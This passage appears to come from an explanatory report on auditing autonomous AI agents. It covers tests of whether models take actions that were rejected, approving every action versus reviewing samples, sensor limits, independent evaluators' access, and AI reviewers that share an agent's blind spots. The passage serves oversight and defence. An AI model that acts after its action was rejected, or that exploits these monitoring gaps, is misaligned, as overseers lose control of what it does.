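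The models did better in a separate test, where none of the three took a rejected action in 100 trials each. By the researchers' method, each model's true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. An auditor can run the same kind of test on any approval step by rejecting a harmless request on an isolated copy of the system and checking whether the action happens.

### Approving every action or reviewing a sample

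If an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and each takes 20 seconds to approve, a person would need about 56 hours a week to approve them all, even before approval fatigue sets in. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a different arrangement for reversible actions. An accountable person sets limits in advance, the agent works freely within them, and a supervisor reviews a sample afterwards and can stop the agent at any time.

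Ghanem expects this to catch more errors than having people approve every action when there are many actions, but hasn't tested this hypothesis. It would be wrong if people who approved every action kept catching the same share of errors as the number of actions rose.

The limits would have to do most of the work. Suppose they block a share $b$ of violations, the supervisor reviews a share $s$ of the remaining actions, and the supervisor notices a share $c$ of the violations in that sample. The total share caught is

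$$b + (1-b) \times s \times c.$$

Without limits, a supervisor who reviews 200 of the 10,000 actions and notices 95% of the violations among them catches only 1.9% of all violations. Someone who has to review every action before approving it should catch more than that, even when tired. If limits block 60% of violations, the share blocked or caught rises to about 61%, and reviewing the sample accounts for less than one percentage point of that.

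So Ghanem's hypothesis depends on how well people can write limits. In Yan's experiment, advance policies did worse than approval of each action, but the experiment covered only one simulated day. Ghanem's hypothesis concerns volumes large enough to wear people down.

Sampling is more useful for finding limits that are too wide, because a single violation inside the limits shows the problem. If ten such violations happen each week, a random 2% sample has about an 18% chance of including at least one in a given week and about a 91% chance over 12 weeks. The owner can then tighten the limit for all later actions. Sampling is too slow for irreversible actions, which still need approval beforehand.

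A random sample consists mostly of routine work. In Jarmak's example, 950 of 1,000 items are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A proportional sample of 100 contains only two defective items, so a reviewer who misses one appears to catch half of all defects. An auditor can sample unusual actions more heavily, such as an agent's first use of a tool, and then adjust for this when estimating the overall rate. Ghanem also recommends planting known errors to measure how many a reviewer notices.

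### Can the system observe enough to act alone?

People often intend a system to act only under certain conditions. If the system can't detect those conditions, it can't follow the intention, however good its software is. If it can't distinguish situations $s_1$ and $s_2$, it will behave the same way in both, so the only actions it can safely take alone are those in both $I(s_1)$ and $I(s_2)$.

*Measurement-Access Risk Frontiers for Autonomous Scientific Control* (Peng, 2026) proposes an audit for this problem in robotic laboratories. A chemist may notice that a reagent is old or has changed colour, but a robot that takes over the work may have no sensor for either. The auditor defines what the robot's action should achieve, lists only the information the robot has before acting, and estimates how much better it could do with full information. The auditor then finds out which extra measurements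 would close the gap.

Suppose half of a laboratory's bottles are fresh and need a 10 ml dose, while the other half are old and need 14 ml. If the robot can't tell them apart, its best dose is 12 ml, and its average squared error is 4. Better software can't reduce this. If $T$ is the correct dose and $Y$ is everything the robot observes, the lowest average squared error that any controller can achieve is

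$$\mathbb{E}\left[(T - \mathbb{E}[T \mid Y])^2\right].$$

A colour sensor that identifies a bottle's age correctly 90% of the time lowers the error to $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 4^2 = 1.44$, which closes 64% of the gap. If the laboratory can tolerate an error of at most 1, the robot still shouldn't choose doses alone. The laboratory could put readable dates on the bottles, have a person check their age, or let the robot use only fresh ones.

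The information also has to arrive in time. In one of Peng's simulations, a controller had to counteract a hidden force that kept changing direction. An extra signal supplied some of the missing information, but only what arrived before the controller acted could improve that action.

Peng supports the method with proofs and computer experiments, but its value in working laboratories is still uncertain. The method also requires someone to suspect that a bottle's age matters. Operating records can help, because whenever a person has overruled the system, the auditor can ask what the person noticed and whether the system had any way to detect it.

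### Who does the audit

Company staff know the system best and can read its configuration without requesting access. But they may have chosen its permissions themselves, or work for the person who did. Regulators can demand records and withdraw a permit, but their engineers still depend on the company's account of the system. FAA engineers, for example, received documents that didn't describe the low-speed version of MCAS.

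Outside assessors with inside access have some of the advantages of both external and internal auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access can also prompt a company to look more closely itself, as it did when Anthropic collected its cybersecurity transcripts for METR.

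In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

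All three limits matter for excess autonomy. An agreed scope may leave out the part of the company with the problem, because nobody there suspects it. During a delay, outsiders may keep relying on a system whose permissions are too broad. Redactions are easier to justify, since a report that includes a working credential could help an attacker. An assessor could report how serious the problem is at once and publish the details after the company has fixed it.

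Readers also need to know whether the redactions affect the conclusions. METR stated that the four companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. In a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that the public version leaves out. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

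An auditor from another organisation may still have the same blind spots as the system. This is most likely when the auditor relies on an AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent. Ghanem suggests measuring this overlap by dividing the share of the agent's own errors that the reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. A reviewer that misses 30% of the agent's errors and 10% of the planted ones has a ratio of 3. Testing this reviewer only on planted errors would make it seem better at catching the agent's errors than it is.
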